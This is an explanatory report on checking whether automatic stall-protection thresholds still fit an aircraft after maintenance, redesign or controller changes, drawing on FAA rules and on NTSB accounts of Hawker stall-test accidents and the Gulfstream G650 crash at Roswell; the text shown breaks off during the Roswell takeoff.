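# Validating automatic protection systems after the controlled system is modified or retrained

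## How an automatic protection can stop fitting the system it protects

An automatic protection monitors a machine for an approaching hazard and then warns the operator, limits what the operator can command, or takes over. Aircraft have protections against stalling, cars against skidding, and fusion machines against the sudden collapse of the hot plasma inside them. The protection is separate from the controlled system, which is the machine itself, and from the controller, which is the person, program or trained network that steers the machine in normal operation.

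Engineers choose a threshold, the measured value at which the protection acts, and test it on one machine with one controller. If someone later repairs a wing, moves a sensor, rewrites the software or retrains the neural network, the test results may no longer apply. The protection can then act too late even though it still works as designed.

Aircraft stall protection is a good first example because test pilots can measure the hazard directly and regulators have specified how much warning is enough.

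### Stall, and the devices that guard against it

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon, so an aircraft sinking steeply with a level nose has a large angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical value, past which the smooth flow over the wing breaks up and the wing stalls. A stalled aircraft no longer has enough lift to support its weight and is hard to control (Schuet, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2017, *Vertical Motion Simulator Experiment on Stall Recovery Guidance*, NASA). The critical angle is an example of a hazard boundary, the set of conditions at which the harmful event begins.

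Pilots mostly fly by airspeed, so it helps to see how speed and angle go together. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives the relation in its flight test guide, *AC 25-7D* (2018):

C_L = nW / (qS)

Here W is the aircraft's weight, S the wing area, and q the pressure of the oncoming air, which grows with the square of the speed. The load factor n is the ratio of lift to weight, equal to 1 in steady level flight. C_L, the lift coefficient, rises with the angle of attack until the stall. When the aircraft slows, q falls, and the pilot has to raise the angle of attack to support the same weight. The 1-g stall speed is the speed at which C_L reaches its maximum with n equal to 1.

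In a level turn at 48° of bank, the wing has to produce lift equal to 1.5 times the aircraft's weight, which raises the stall speed by a factor of √1.5, or about 22 percent. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in straight flight therefore stalls at about 122 knots in that turn, but its critical angle of attack is roughly the same. Stall devices generally act on angle of attack because a fixed speed would be a poor threshold.

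Under the certification regulation (FAA, 2022), an aircraft counts as stalled when it pitches nose-down and the pilot cannot readily stop it, or when buffeting (shaking of the airframe by disturbed air) is strong enough to deter the pilot from slowing further. Milder buffeting can serve as a natural warning before the stall, but on modern airliners it is usually too weak, so manufacturers fit a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column.

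A stick pusher pushes the control column forward at a chosen angle of attack. According to the FAA's *1-g Stall Speed as the Basis for Compliance With Part 25* (2002), manufacturers typically fit one when the aircraft's natural stall is unacceptable. The push gives the pilot an unmistakable sign, keeps the aircraft out of the natural stall, and legally counts as the stall. The manufacturer therefore chooses the angle at which the certified stall occurs, and the pusher protects the aircraft only as long as the natural stall happens at a higher angle.

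In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and they can limit the angle of attack directly. Even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computer holds the angle below a maximum. Airliners with such envelope protection have been in service since the late 1980s, according to the FAA's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017), written by a working group on flight testing. The maximum is still a value in software, and whether it is safe depends on the angle at which that particular wing stalls.

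Full stalls still occasionally occur on aircraft with these warning systems, and Schuet and colleagues note that in several cases the pilots then moved the controls in the wrong direction.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a protection meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification fits the real hazard. Suppose a stick shaker is specified to vibrate the column at 12°. A technician can verify this on the ground by turning the angle-of-attack sensor to 12° and feeling the column. That test can't validate the 12° threshold, because whether 12° is early enough depends on the wing.

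The FAA's stall rules once stopped matching the hazard as wing designs changed. For decades, they defined stall speed as the lowest speed a test pilot reached during the stall manoeuvre. This worked well on early airliners with fairly straight wings, because the nose dropped close to the 1-g stall speed. But swept-wing aircraft can slow well below the speed of maximum lift before anything obvious happens, and for most airliners the 1-g stall speed was about 6 percent above the recorded minimum.

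The warning rule of the time called for seven knots above that minimum speed, or less if the warning was especially clear. The FAA found that keeping the warning at about the same speed would have put it only one or two knots above the 1-g stall speed, which it called unacceptable. A stick shaker could therefore meet the seven-knot rule and still give very little warning before the wing could no longer produce enough lift to support the airplane.

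It is less clear that this did any harm. The FAA reported in its proposal for the change, *1-g Stall Speed as the Basis for Compliance With Part 25* (1996), that accident records for 1983–1992 showed no accident caused by an inappropriate reference stall speed. The agency justified the new definition on aerodynamic grounds and by the small cost of the change.

### The US stall-warning rule

The present rule is section 25.207 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.207), which applies to transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners and larger business jets. CustomsMobile's *§ 25.207*, a copy of the regulation checked in February 2026, begins by requiring a stall warning that is "clear and distinctive to the pilot" and early enough to prevent an inadvertent stall, in straight and turning flight, with flaps and landing gear in any normal position. The warning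 may come from natural buffeting or from a device, but a light or display that the crew has to look at is not acceptable by itself.

The measurable conditions below use two different stall speeds. One is the speed at which the test pilot identifies the stall from the nose drop, the buffeting or the pusher. The other is the reference stall speed, V_SR, which must not be lower than the 1-g stall speed.

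| Situation | How the pilot flies the test | What the warning must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Every normal configuration | Slowing by no more than 1 knot per second | Begin above the speed at which the pilot identifies the stall, by at least 5 knots or 5 percent, whichever is greater |
| Straight flight, engines idling | Slowing by no more than 1 knot per second | Begin at least 3 knots or 3 percent, whichever is greater, above V_SR |
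| Ice on the aircraft | Slowing by no more than 1 knot per second | Let the pilot avoid the stall when recovery starts no sooner than 3 seconds after the warning |
| Slowing turn, with or without ice | At least 1.5 g, slowing by at least 2 knots per second | Let the pilot avoid the stall when recovery starts no sooner than 1 second after the warning |
| Ice on the aircraft, before the ice protection is working | Slowing by no more than 1 knot per second | Let the pilot avoid the stall after a 1-second delay, or after 3 seconds if the warning is of a different kind from the one in clear air |

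The speeds are calibrated airspeeds, meaning instrument readings corrected for known errors. Above 100 knots, the percentages apply instead of the fixed figures, so a large jet that stalls at 140 knots needs 7 knots of warning under the 5 percent condition.

The two speed margins are consistent for an aircraft with a stick pusher. The FAA (2022) text on stall speeds requires V_SR to be above the speed at which the pusher acts by at least 2 knots or 2 percent, whichever is greater. The stick shaker gives its warning 3 knots above V_SR, so it starts at least 5 knots before the pusher.

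The stall warning margin must also hold despite ordinary variation between aircraft of the same type. In AC 25-7D, the FAA advises manufacturers to demonstrate the margin with the warning system at the most critical setting expected in production, usually the one that triggers at the highest angle of attack. If a stick pusher determines V_SR, they may test with both the warning system and the pusher at nominal settings, unless their tolerances could combine to produce a smaller margin.

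### From knots to seconds

A margin in knots becomes a time once the rate of slowing is known:

time available = speed margin ÷ rate of deceleration

At 1 knot per second, a 5-knot margin lasts 5 seconds. At 3 knots per second, the highest rate in the turning stall tests, it would last about 1.7 seconds. A speed margin measured in a gentle deceleration is therefore a weak guide for a rapid deceleration, which is presumably why the condition for turns specifies a delay in seconds but no speed.

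In the test for turns, the pilot sets up a slowing turn, waits for the stall warning, keeps the same pull on the stick for one more second, and then recovers. The aircraft fails if it shows any sign of a stall.

Two quantities make the idea usable outside aviation. The warning lead time is the time of hazard onset minus the time of the warning, and it is negative when the warning comes after the hazard has begun. The required response time is the time needed to notice the warning, decide, act and let the action take effect. The protection passes only if

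warning lead time > required response time

The delays of one and three seconds in the US rule stand in for the time a pilot takes to notice the warning and decide to act. The rest of the required response time, while the nose comes down and the angle of attack falls, depends on the aircraft. The flight test includes this time, so no one has to calculate it. On an iced aircraft slowing at 1 knot per second, a warning exactly 3 seconds before the stall would fail, because the pilot would begin to act at the moment of the stall.

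An automatic protection, such as a stick pusher or a fly-by-wire limit, eliminates the delay from human reaction, but sensor delay, computing time and the aircraft's response time remain.

### Four ways a change can break the protection

There are four ways a change to the machine, its controller or its protection can stop the inequality from holding. These categories were devised for this report and do not come from a standard.

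The point at which a system becomes unsafe can shift while the protection's threshold stays fixed. Ice, frost, insects or dirt on an aircraft's wing, or dents along its leading edge, can make it stall at a smaller angle of attack, possibly before the stick shaker warns the pilot. The FAA asks manufacturers to show that neither foreseeable contamination nor leading-edge damage within maintenance limits causes a stall before the warning or close to it. In past programmes, manufacturers have used 40-grit sandpaper to represent residual ice or frost.

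The same sensor reading can come to correspond to a different true value. Many aircraft measure angle of attack with a vane, a small fin on the fuselage that turns to line up with the airflow. If the angle between wing and fuselage varies slightly from one aircraft to the next, the same vane position corresponds to a different true angle at the wing. The FAA lists this variation among the tolerances to allow for when testing a stick pusher. Replacing a sensor or adjusting it wrongly has the same effect.

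The controller can approach the boundary faster or by a new route. Even if the wing and the stall warning are unchanged, a new autopilot may pull harder than the old one, or reach high angles of attack in a turn where the old one reached them in level flight. The FAA advises testing whether the stall warning is adequate when the automatic flight control system flies the aircraft into the stall, unless that system cannot go past the warning angle.

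Faster entries can also end in a rougher stall. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.201 Stall demonstration* allows a bank of about 60° in the direction of the turn during recovery from a turning stall entered while slowing by up to 1 knot per second, and about 90° at higher rates. A recovery time measured after slow entries may be too short for fast ones.

Finally, the protection itself can change. An engineer may edit the threshold, or add a filter that smooths out jitter from turbulence in the sensor signal. The filtered value lags behind the true one, so the protection acts later. Phase advance makes it act earlier, at a smaller angle, when the angle is rising quickly.

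Phase advance makes the protection depend on fine details of how the controller moves the stick. AC 25-7D warns test pilots that small stick movements just before the pusher acts can make it act earlier or later while hardly changing the average deceleration. Two controllers with the same average deceleration could therefore get different warnings from the same device.

An invented example puts numbers on all this. A wing stalls at 14°, the shaker starts at 12°, the angle of attack rises by 1° per second, and the pilot and aircraft together need 1.5 seconds. The lead time is

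lead = (stall angle − warning angle − sensor error) ÷ rate of rise − delay

where the sensor error is the number of degrees by which the sensor reads low. With no error and no delay, the lead is (14 − 12) ÷ 1 = 2 seconds, and the protection passes with half a second to spare. Now make one change at a time, going back to the original aircraft before each.

| Change | Calculation | Lead time | Longer than 1.5 s? |
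|---|---|---|---|
| None | (14 − 12) ÷ 1 | 2 s | Yes |
| The wing now stalls at 11.5° | (11.5 − 12) ÷ 1 | −0.5 s | No, the warning follows the stall |
| The sensor reads 1° low | (14 − 12 − 1) ÷ 1 | 1 s | No |
| A retrained controller raises the angle at 4° per second | (14 − 12) ÷ 4 | 0.5 s | No |
| A new filter delays the warning by 0.8 s | (14 − 12) ÷ 1 − 0.8 | 1.2 s | No |

Suppose a technician repeats the ground test, turning the vane until the display reads 12° and checking that the column shakes. The aircraft passes in every row. Even the filter is easy to miss unless somebody times the response. Finding the lowered stall angle requires stalling the aircraft or having other good evidence of where it stalls. A low reading can be detected by comparing it with an independent measurement of the true angle, and the faster approach can be detected only when the new controller is flying.

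Small changes also add up. A sensor that reads 0.4° low leaves a lead of 1.6 seconds, and so does a filter that adds 0.4 seconds of delay. Each change passes on its own, but an aircraft with both has a lead of 1.2 seconds and fails, even though the separate calculation for each change was correct.

### Why not simply warn earlier?

Lowering the threshold can give ample lead time under any plausible change, but it also causes more nuisance activations, in which the protection acts with no hazard near. This is because aircraft spend useful time at fairly high angles of attack, especially during take-off, landing and turns. A crew that has felt the column shake many times in safe flight has some reason to doubt it the next time. With a pusher, even a single unwanted push may be dangerous close to the ground.

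The FAA faced this choice when it redefined the stall speed. If it had kept the old seven-knot warning margin but measured it from the new, higher reference speed, aircraft would have had to fly faster at take-off and landing to manoeuvre without setting off the warning. Operators would have had to carry less on some runways, and the agency did not think the safety record justified that cost. It had already rejected a margin of one or two knots as too small. It proposed three knots or 3 percent as a "reasonable balance" between time to avert the stall and room to manoeuvre, and the rule still uses that figure.

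The test guidance addresses both sides of that balance. Manufacturers check the warning margin with the shaker set to the latest point likely in production. They also check how steeply the aircraft can bank before the shaker starts, and setting the shaker to the earliest point likely in production should reduce that angle by no more than 2°. Even so, the FAA accepts that it may be impossible to rule out unwanted pusher activation in severe windshear, a sudden change of wind over a short distance.

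Suppose that gusts and ordinary turns regularly take the invented aircraft to 9°. After the wing's stall angle falls to 11.5°, the threshold has to be below 10° to give more than 1.5 seconds of warning, so a threshold between 9° and 10° still works. With the retrained controller, which raises the angle at 4° per second, the threshold has to be below 8°, so the shaker would go off in ordinary flight and no fixed threshold works. The engineers could restrain the controller, shorten the response, or use phase advance so that the shaker starts early only when the angle is rising fast. Phase advance would bring back some of the nuisance activations, because gusts also raise the angle fast.

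## Hawker business jets: stall tests after wing maintenance

After certain routine work on the wings of a Hawker business jet, the operator must stall the aircraft in flight before returning it to service. Reassembling the wing can lower the angle at which it stalls, and a ground check of the stick shaker would not show this. At least five of these test flights have gone wrong, two of them fatally. In four of the five, the wing stalled before the stick shaker started or just as it did. Investigators have not yet published the sequence of events for the fifth.

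After the second fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the events together in a report. *Establish Pilot Training and Experience Qualification Criteria and Stall Test Plan* (AIR-26-01, 2026) deals mainly with the Hawker 750, 800, 800XP, 850XP and 900XP. About 664 of these jets are in service. They are out of production, and Textron Aviation now holds their type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design.

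### Why work on the leading edge calls for a stall

Hawker wings have porous panels along the leading edge that release de-icing fluid, a system called TKS. Every four years, mechanics remove the leading edges and the panels to check for cracks and corrosion. The manufacturer's structural repair manual requires a stall test if mechanics removed the whole leading-edge assembly for any reason, or removed or installed two or more panels on one side.

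Air speeds up sharply as it rounds the front of a wing, so a small step there can make the flow separate at a lower angle of attack. The Hawker's wing section produces much of its lift near the front, and NASA specialists consider such sections sensitive to leading-edge contamination, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a crash in Utah. The repair manual therefore requires a gap of 0.02 to 0.15 inches (0.5 to 3.8 mm) between the leading-edge skin and the wing skin, and a profile within −0.01 and +0.02 inches (−0.25 to +0.5 mm). Even a ridge in the sealant between the two skins can worsen the aircraft's stall behavior.

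Two vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and a two-channel computer combines their readings with the flap setting. Either channel can start the stick shaker, but the stick pusher acts only when both agree. The pusher's trigger point changes with how fast the angle is rising, a form of phase advance. The shaker is designed to start at an airspeed 7 to 9 percent above the stall speed, but the system does not measure the condition of the wing.

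A short calculation shows how much damage the margin can absorb. At a given weight, the maximum lift coefficient varies with the inverse square of the stall speed, so the loss of maximum lift that would use up the whole margin is

lost lift = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + speed margin)²

If the wing behaves normally up to the stall, a 13 percent loss of maximum lift eliminates a 7 percent warning margin, and a 16 percent loss eliminates a 9 percent margin. A defect that reduces the wing's maximum lift by about a sixth therefore leaves no warning before the stall.

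### How the crew flies the test

The operator first checks on the ground that the shaker and pusher work. The flight then validates their thresholds against the reassembled wing.

The Pilot's Operating Manual allows the test only in daylight and clear air with a good horizon, at least 10,000 feet above both the ground and any cloud, but below 18,000 feet above sea level. Cloud tops higher than 8,000 feet therefore rule out the test. The aircraft's exterior must be free of ice, the autopilot off, the stall protection working and the ventral tank (a fuel tank under the fuselage) empty.

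The pilot trims the aircraft at 1.4 times its stall speed, sets a constant thrust, and keeps the wings level while slowing by no more than 1 knot per second. The shaker should activate before the pusher. Unlike a pilot in normal service, the test pilot keeps slowing after the shaker starts, lets the pusher lower the nose, and recovers only after the pusher releases.

The natural stall should come after the shaker and the pusher, if it happens at all. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on a crash in Michigan, the manual also allows a stall that coincides with the pusher, provided that normal use of the ailerons, which control roll, keeps the bank within 20°. The aircraft fails if it stalls before the shaker or the pusher, or if it rolls more than 20° by itself and the ailerons cannot stop it. It also fails if "aileron snatch" occurs, in which disturbed air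 moves the ailerons against the pilot's input. According to Aviation Week's *Lessons Learned From Hawker Stall Checks*, this can wrench the control wheel out of the pilot's hands.

These criteria concern the order of events, but they also affect how much warning the crew gets. If the shaker starts 7 knots before the pusher and the stall comes no earlier than the pusher, a crew slowing at 1 knot per second has at least 7 seconds of warning before the stall. That margin depends on the shaker starting at the right speed, and a former factory test pilot told the NTSB that no guidance specifies where the first warning should occur or how many flap and landing-gear settings to test.

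When an aircraft fails the stall test, mechanics look for defects and correct them, and the crew repeats the flight. If the aircraft still rolls too much, the manual lets mechanics move the stall trigger, a small part bolted to the leading edge, by no more than 0.05 inches (1.3 mm). Moving it the wrong way can make the stall worse. A single wing repair can therefore lead to several deliberate stalls in an aircraft that has already failed the test. Derek Jordan, a former examiner with 10,500 hours in Hawkers, told the trade publication AIN that he needed six flights in November 2000 to correct a violent roll on a Hawker 700.

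### Five test flights

| Date | Aircraft and place | Order of stall and warning | Cause found or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Hawker 125-800 | Stall before shaker and pusher | Bent vortex generators |
| March 2005 | Hawker 800XP, Florida | Stall with no shaker or pusher | Bent vortex generators |
| May 2006 | BAe 125-800A, Nebraska | Stall with no shaker or pusher | Ice or frost on the wing |
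| February 2024 | Hawker 900XP, Utah | Stall as the shaker started, before the pusher | Probably ice, though the fire destroyed evidence about the maintenance |
| October 2025 | Hawker 800XP, Michigan | Not yet public | None yet, and the weather does not point to ice |

Vortex generators are small fins on top of the wing that improve the airflow over it. The 1993 case is known from a leaflet in which the manufacturer told operators to clean the top of the wing carefully and to straighten or replace any bent fins. It seems that careless washing alone could change how the aircraft stalls.

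In the 2005 case, the aircraft rolled three times to the right and lost about 3,000 feet before the crew recovered. Mechanics found bent vortex generators and replaced the whole set. The manufacturer's test pilots then stalled the aircraft again and found nothing wrong, which is good evidence that the vortex generators had caused the rolls.

### The 2006 numbers

The Nebraska aircraft belonged to Raytheon, which then held the type certificate. Two company pilots flew it, with four technicians on board. Plane Crash Map's *N71MT accident description*, which reproduces the NTSB's factual report, gives the speeds the crew calculated for the aircraft's weight: 115 knots for the shaker, 107.5 for the pusher and 105.5 for the stall. The captain said the right wing dropped at about 126 knots, and the flight recorder shows 125.5.

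Assume that the aircraft was slowing by 1 knot per second. The shaker's lead time then works out as follows:

planned lead = (115 − 105.5) ÷ 1 = 9.5 seconds

actual lead = (115 − 125.5) ÷ 1 = −10.5 seconds

The crew expected the stick shaker to warn them nearly ten seconds before the stall, but the wing stalled before it activated. If the aircraft had kept slowing in level flight, the shaker would have activated more than ten seconds after the stall and the stick pusher 18 seconds after it, but the aircraft was upside down within four seconds.

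The aircraft stalled at a speed 19 percent above the calculated one, which corresponds to a loss of about 29 percent of the wing's maximum lift. To restore 9.5 seconds of warning on that wing, the shaker would have had to start at 135 knots, 28 percent above the stall speed of a clean wing. A shaker set to start that early on every aircraft would probably activate during much of ordinary slow flight.

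A technician had seen frost near the wing root, an area not visible from the pilots' seats, and had told the pilots, but they went ahead with the test. The NTSB concluded that ice had caused the early stall. Jordan was sceptical when he spoke to AIN that year, because the proposed explanations did not seem to him enough to account for a stall 20 knots early. But inspectors later found the wing's contour and stall triggers within limits, and when Raytheon stalled the same aircraft again, the shaker and pusher worked normally. Ice would have melted before that second test, but a lasting defect should have shown up again.

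The aircraft lost about 11,000 feet and pulled more than 6 g in the recovery. All six people on board had minor injuries. The co-pilot moved to push the control column forward, which reduces the angle of attack, but the captain told him to stay off the controls. The NTSB put the captain's handling first in its probable cause and listed the ice as a contributing factor.

### Ice in Utah, clear air in Michigan

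The crew of the Hawker 900XP left Grand Junction, Colorado, on 7 February 2024, the day after the aircraft returned from maintenance, and planned to do the stall test on the way to Washington state. Sleet was falling at the airport. When a witness asked about finding a gap in the clouds for the test, the captain answered, "we'll just get above them."

The pilots levelled off at 20,000 feet, about 5,000 feet above the clouds. The test had to be flown no higher than 18,000 feet and at least 10,000 feet above the clouds, so no altitude would have met both limits that day. They had climbed through cloud in icing conditions, probably with the wing's ice protection off. The NTSB suggests they may have left it off to keep de-icing fluid from disturbing the airflow during the test.

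The flight recorder shows that the aircraft slowed steadily, within the prescribed 1 knot per second. The shaker started at about 117.5 knots, one knot below its design speed, and the pusher acted at about 113.5 knots, three knots above its design speed. The NTSB judged both to be correct for the aircraft's weight and load factor. But the wing stalled as the shaker started, so the crew had no advance warning, and the aircraft banked 83° to the right in two seconds. The crew applied full left aileron and full power and held the control column all the way back. These inputs made the stall and spin worse, and both pilots died.

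The cockpit microphone recorded a sound consistent with the stick shaker at 10:46:33, four seconds before the roll, and the co-pilot called out "one nineteen". The final report does not reconcile this with its finding that the crew had no warning. If the shaker did start then, it gave about four seconds of warning, roughly half of what the design speeds imply. The warning might have made little difference, because the crew was waiting for the pusher, which acted about two seconds after the roll began.

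The NTSB attributed the early stall to ice. NASA had tested a similar wing section in an icing tunnel and found that two minutes of exposure cut the maximum lift by about 40 percent and the stall angle by more than 6°. The recorded speeds imply that this aircraft lost only 11 to 14 percent of its maximum lift. It stalled at about 118 knots, whereas a 40 percent loss would have raised its stall speed above 140 knots. The tunnel result shows that a short encounter with ice can be severe, but not how much lift this wing lost.

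A reassembly error could also cause a loss that small. The NTSB's performance study named ice and maintenance as the two possible explanations. The fire destroyed most of the leading edges, but the agency considered a maintenance error less likely because inspectors had checked the work several times. Ice is still the better explanation, given the cloud, the sleet and the switched-off ice protection. But the evidence is weaker than in the 2006 case because this was the aircraft's first stall since reassembly, and the test could not be repeated afterwards.

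The Michigan crash on 16 October 2025 also followed maintenance in which mechanics removed the leading edges and TKS panels. The Hawker 800XP levelled off at 15,000 feet, within the manual's limits. It then descended rapidly, and one pilot radioed in Spanish that they were in a stall and recovering. Both pilots and a maintenance representative died.

The skies were clear this time, and NTSB (2026) wrote in a notice to operators that its preliminary review of the weather "does not suggest a structural icing scenario". That makes a fault in the wing's assembly or condition a more serious possibility than it was in Utah, but does not establish one. The published flight path comes from radio position reports, which do not show when the shaker or pusher acted. The NTSB had issued no final report or probable cause by late August 2026, according to Just Helicopters' *The NTSB's Hawker 900XP, N900VA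 final accident report*, and appears to have issued neither since.

### A test that can cause the accident it looks for

If the wing is sound, the stick shaker and pusher activate before the stall and the crew sees little that is unusual. Otherwise, the first sign of a problem may be a violent roll. According to the manual, these aircraft give no natural buffet before the stall, so the crew cannot rely on buffet as a cue to back off. Any warning would have to come from the shaker, whose timing they are testing.

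A simulator is little help in finding the fault because it represents a standard wing and does not reflect how mechanics reassembled a particular one. It may not prepare the crew well either. When the NTSB tried the accident manoeuvre in a simulator at the facility where the Utah pilots had trained, with light ice selected, the shaker started at 122 knots and the aircraft did not roll. Training there taught pilots to recognise and avoid stalls. An instructor described the stick pusher exercise as a demonstration with no required standard of proficiency.

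The written requirements for the pilot were also loose. The repair manual calls for someone "familiar" with the stall system and the aircraft's stall characteristics, and the operating manual says pilots should have stalled a Hawker before. The Utah captain had been on one stall test, as co-pilot four years earlier, and his co-pilot had been on none. In Michigan, the maintenance company gave the captain a list of experienced test pilots for hire, but the crew could not arrange for one to fly and did the test themselves.

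Few pilots are experienced in these stall tests. Former Hawker chief test pilot Gary Grommet has flown more than 400 of them, AIN reported in its account of the accidents. He uses the same test card and fuel loads each time, inspects the vortex generators beforehand, stays clear of icing and usually flies between 14,000 and 16,000 feet. A former production test pilot told the NTSB that no school teaches stall testing and that he had learned it from colleagues. Production has ended, so new pilots can no longer learn it that way. If all 664 aircraft keep to the four-year inspection schedule, they need about 166 tests a year, not counting repeats.

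After the 2006 incident, Raytheon wrote a syllabus on stall testing and recovery but put it only in its internal production test procedures. The Hawker 800XP and 900XP operating manuals still have no recovery checklist for a stall that goes wrong, and the 800XP repair manual cites the wrong book for the test procedure. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's review of this material had been inadequate.

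Aviation Week reasonably asks whether post-maintenance pilots should be flying so close to the aircraft's limits. The argument for the test is that a badly assembled wing could otherwise go unnoticed for years, because crews in normal service should never reach a stall, and then stall without warning if a crew flew too slowly. It is better to discover the fault in a planned test at 15,000 feet, provided that the crew can recover. The NTSB did not recommend abolishing the test. Bombardier already trains and authorises pilots for similar tests on some Learjets and gives them a dedicated manual with recovery techniques.

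Training for stall tests is also risky. Three people died near Beaumont, Texas, in 2003 while practising stalls in a Hawker, which is why the NTSB wants the manufacturer to authorise the training. A simpler precaution is to carry only the pilots on test flights. The 2006 flight had four technicians on board, and the maintenance representative who died in Michigan was not one of the pilots.

### The seven urgent recommendations

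The NTSB made five recommendations to Textron, one to the FAA and one to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group for companies that operate aircraft.

1. Textron should define the training and experience that pilots need for these tests, and authorise the training.
2. Textron should write a stall test plan that describes unacceptable behaviour, recovery procedures and safety considerations.
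3. Textron should do the same for any other model on the type certificate that needs such tests. The certificate covers 51 models and about 1,188 aircraft in service.
4. Textron should review the manuals and, where necessary, add that ice or invisible defects can cause a stall before the shaker or pusher, and explain how to recover.
5. Textron should tell owners and operators about the accidents and about the skill that the tests demand.
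6. The FAA should require Textron to carry out the first three, and make sure that the information is accurate and in the correct approved manual.
7. The NBAA should inform its members.

Within two weeks, the trade group NBAA (2026) supported the recommendations, published the NTSB's notice and told operators to use only qualified and experienced crews. Neither Textron nor the FAA appears to have replied publicly. In August 2026, the web summary of the NTSB's *Establish Pilot Training and Experience Qualification Criteria and Stall Test Plan* showed no answer from either.

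Most of these measures would make the test safer to fly, and the fourth would also help crews in normal service. None would make the shaker respond to the condition of the wing, so an aircraft that passes its test in clear air can still pick up ice later and stall before the warning.

### The Piper Seminole inquiry

The Hawker manual lists the maintenance work that could change how the aircraft stalls. On other aircraft, pilots may discover a change only when they stall the aircraft. On 24 November 2026, the FAA asked owners, operators and mechanics of the Piper PA-44 Seminole, a light twin-engined aircraft often used for training, to report unusual stalls. *FAA Seeks Information On Unexpected Stall Behavior In Piper Seminoles* (Walsh, 2026) reports that one Seminole rolled 60° or more in a wings-level stall, where the normal limit is 15°. It also pitched down and yawed, and similar behaviour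 appeared with flap settings from zero to 40°.

The cause could be a change in that particular aircraft, and the FAA has asked about dents, flat spots, cracks and other alterations to the wing's shape. But three people were on board, and the agency thinks the behaviour may be more likely with that loading. If so, the wing may not have changed, and the design may always have stalled this way under conditions pilots seldom tried. The FAA wants each report to include the serial number, flight hours, weight, centre of gravity and seating, which should help to separate the two explanations. It gave respondents 30 days and has not decided whether corrective action is necessary.

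## Gulfstream G650: a stall warning set above the real stall angle

On 2 April 2011, an experimental Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled as it left the runway at Roswell, New Mexico. The stick shaker started 1.7 seconds later, when the right wing was already dropping. The two pilots and two flight test engineers on board died.

The G650 was a new design, not an aircraft returning from a maintenance shop like the Hawkers. It was still more than a year from certification, and Gulfstream had only estimated its wing's stall angle near the ground. According to the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the estimate was almost 2° too high, which put the stall warning above the real stall angle.

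### Why a wing stalls at a lower angle near the ground

A wing produces lift by deflecting air downwards. This tilts the flow around the wing, so the wing meets the air at a slightly smaller angle than its attitude and flight path alone would give. Near a runway, the ground restricts the downward flow and reduces the tilt. This ground effect gives the wing more lift and less drag at a given angle of attack, but also makes it stall at a lower angle. The effect fades with height and is negligible above about one wingspan, or 100 feet for the G650.

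Lift rises in a nearly straight line with angle of attack until just before the stall, so as an approximation:

stall angle = zero-lift angle + (maximum C_L ÷ C_L gained per degree)

Suppose a wing has a maximum lift coefficient of 1.6, and far from the ground its lift coefficient rises by 0.10 per degree of angle of attack. It stalls 16° above its zero-lift angle. Near the ground, the lift coefficient might rise by 0.11 per degree, which lowers the stall angle to 14.5°. If the maximum lift coefficient also falls by 5 percent, to 1.52, the wing stalls at 13.8°. An engineer who assumes the maximum stays the same would predict that the stall angle falls by 1.5°, when it actually falls by 2.2°.

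Gulfstream appears to have made this mistake. In October 2010, its engineers put the reduction at 2° based on wind-tunnel tests, the same figure the company had used on earlier aircraft. In March 2011, the engineer leading the takeoff tests revised it to 1.6° after analysing flight data. The revision seems to have been based on the assumption that maximum lift was the same near the ground as in free air.

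That assumption was defensible at the time. A peer-reviewed 2007 paper by an engineer at another manufacturer described maximum lift near the ground as similar to that in flight. Other sources disagreed, and the NTSB concluded that manufacturers in general might not know that maximum lift could fall there. Gulfstream's engineers did not expect flight tests to resolve the question, because they expected the aircraft always to stay below its stall angle near the ground.

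### How Gulfstream set the shaker

The finished G650's main stall protection would be a fly-by-wire limit on angle of attack. The software was not ready, so Gulfstream switched the limit off for the takeoff tests and relied on two warnings, the stick shaker and the pitch limit indicator. The indicator was a mark on the pilots' display showing the nose attitude at which the shaker would start. Both warnings used the same threshold, so an error in it would affect both.

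Gulfstream set the stall warning threshold on a scale from 0 percent, where the wing produces no lift, to 100 percent, where it stalls in free air. The threshold did not account for ground effect. The engineers used their estimate for ground effect to judge whether the threshold left enough margin near the runway.

On 7 March 2011, Gulfstream raised the stick shaker setting from 85 to 90 percent because the shaker kept starting during takeoff tests and invalidating them. Gulfstream was in effect treating these as nuisance activations. But with the flaps set as on the accident flight, an activation close to the runway at the old setting would have meant that the wing was already past its real stall angle. Activations higher in the climb could have been harmless.

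Under the conditions of the accident takeoff, the wing would have stalled at 14.7° in free air. The 1.6° reduction gave an estimated stall angle of 13.1° near the ground. The shaker's threshold was 12.3°, and the wing actually stalled at about 11.2°.

margin believed = 13.1 − 12.3 = 0.8°

margin that existed = 11.2 − 12.3 = −1.1°

The same subtraction for the earlier setting and the earlier estimate shows how the two changes combined.

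| Stall angle near the ground | Margin with shaker at 85 percent (11.6°) | Margin with shaker at 90 percent (12.3°) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7°, from the 2° reduction | 1.1° | 0.4° |
| 13.1°, from the 1.6° reduction | 1.5° | 0.8° |
| 11.2°, as on the accident flight | −0.4° | −1.1° |

Under the old estimate of the stall angle, raising the warning threshold would have left a margin of only 0.4°. Under the new estimate, the margin appeared to be 0.8°, although the aircraft had not changed. Even the old setting would have triggered the warning after the stall, so raising it made an existing fault worse. The head of the airplane performance group told investigators she had not known that raising the threshold by five percentage points would cut the margin by nearly half.

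### The takeoff at Roswell

The test simulated an engine failure during takeoff. At about 105 knots the co-pilot pulled the right engine back to idle, and the captain continued the takeoff. The crew aimed to pass 35 feet at the takeoff safety speed, V2, which was 135 knots for this run. A lower V2 shortens the takeoff, and Gulfstream had guaranteed a takeoff distance of 6,000 feet for the aircraft, though with a different flap setting.

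On all 11 completed takeoffs that morning, the aircraft had been 4 to 12 knots too fast at 35 feet. The crew tried to reduce the speed by progressively shortening their pause at the target pitch of 9° before raising the nose further.

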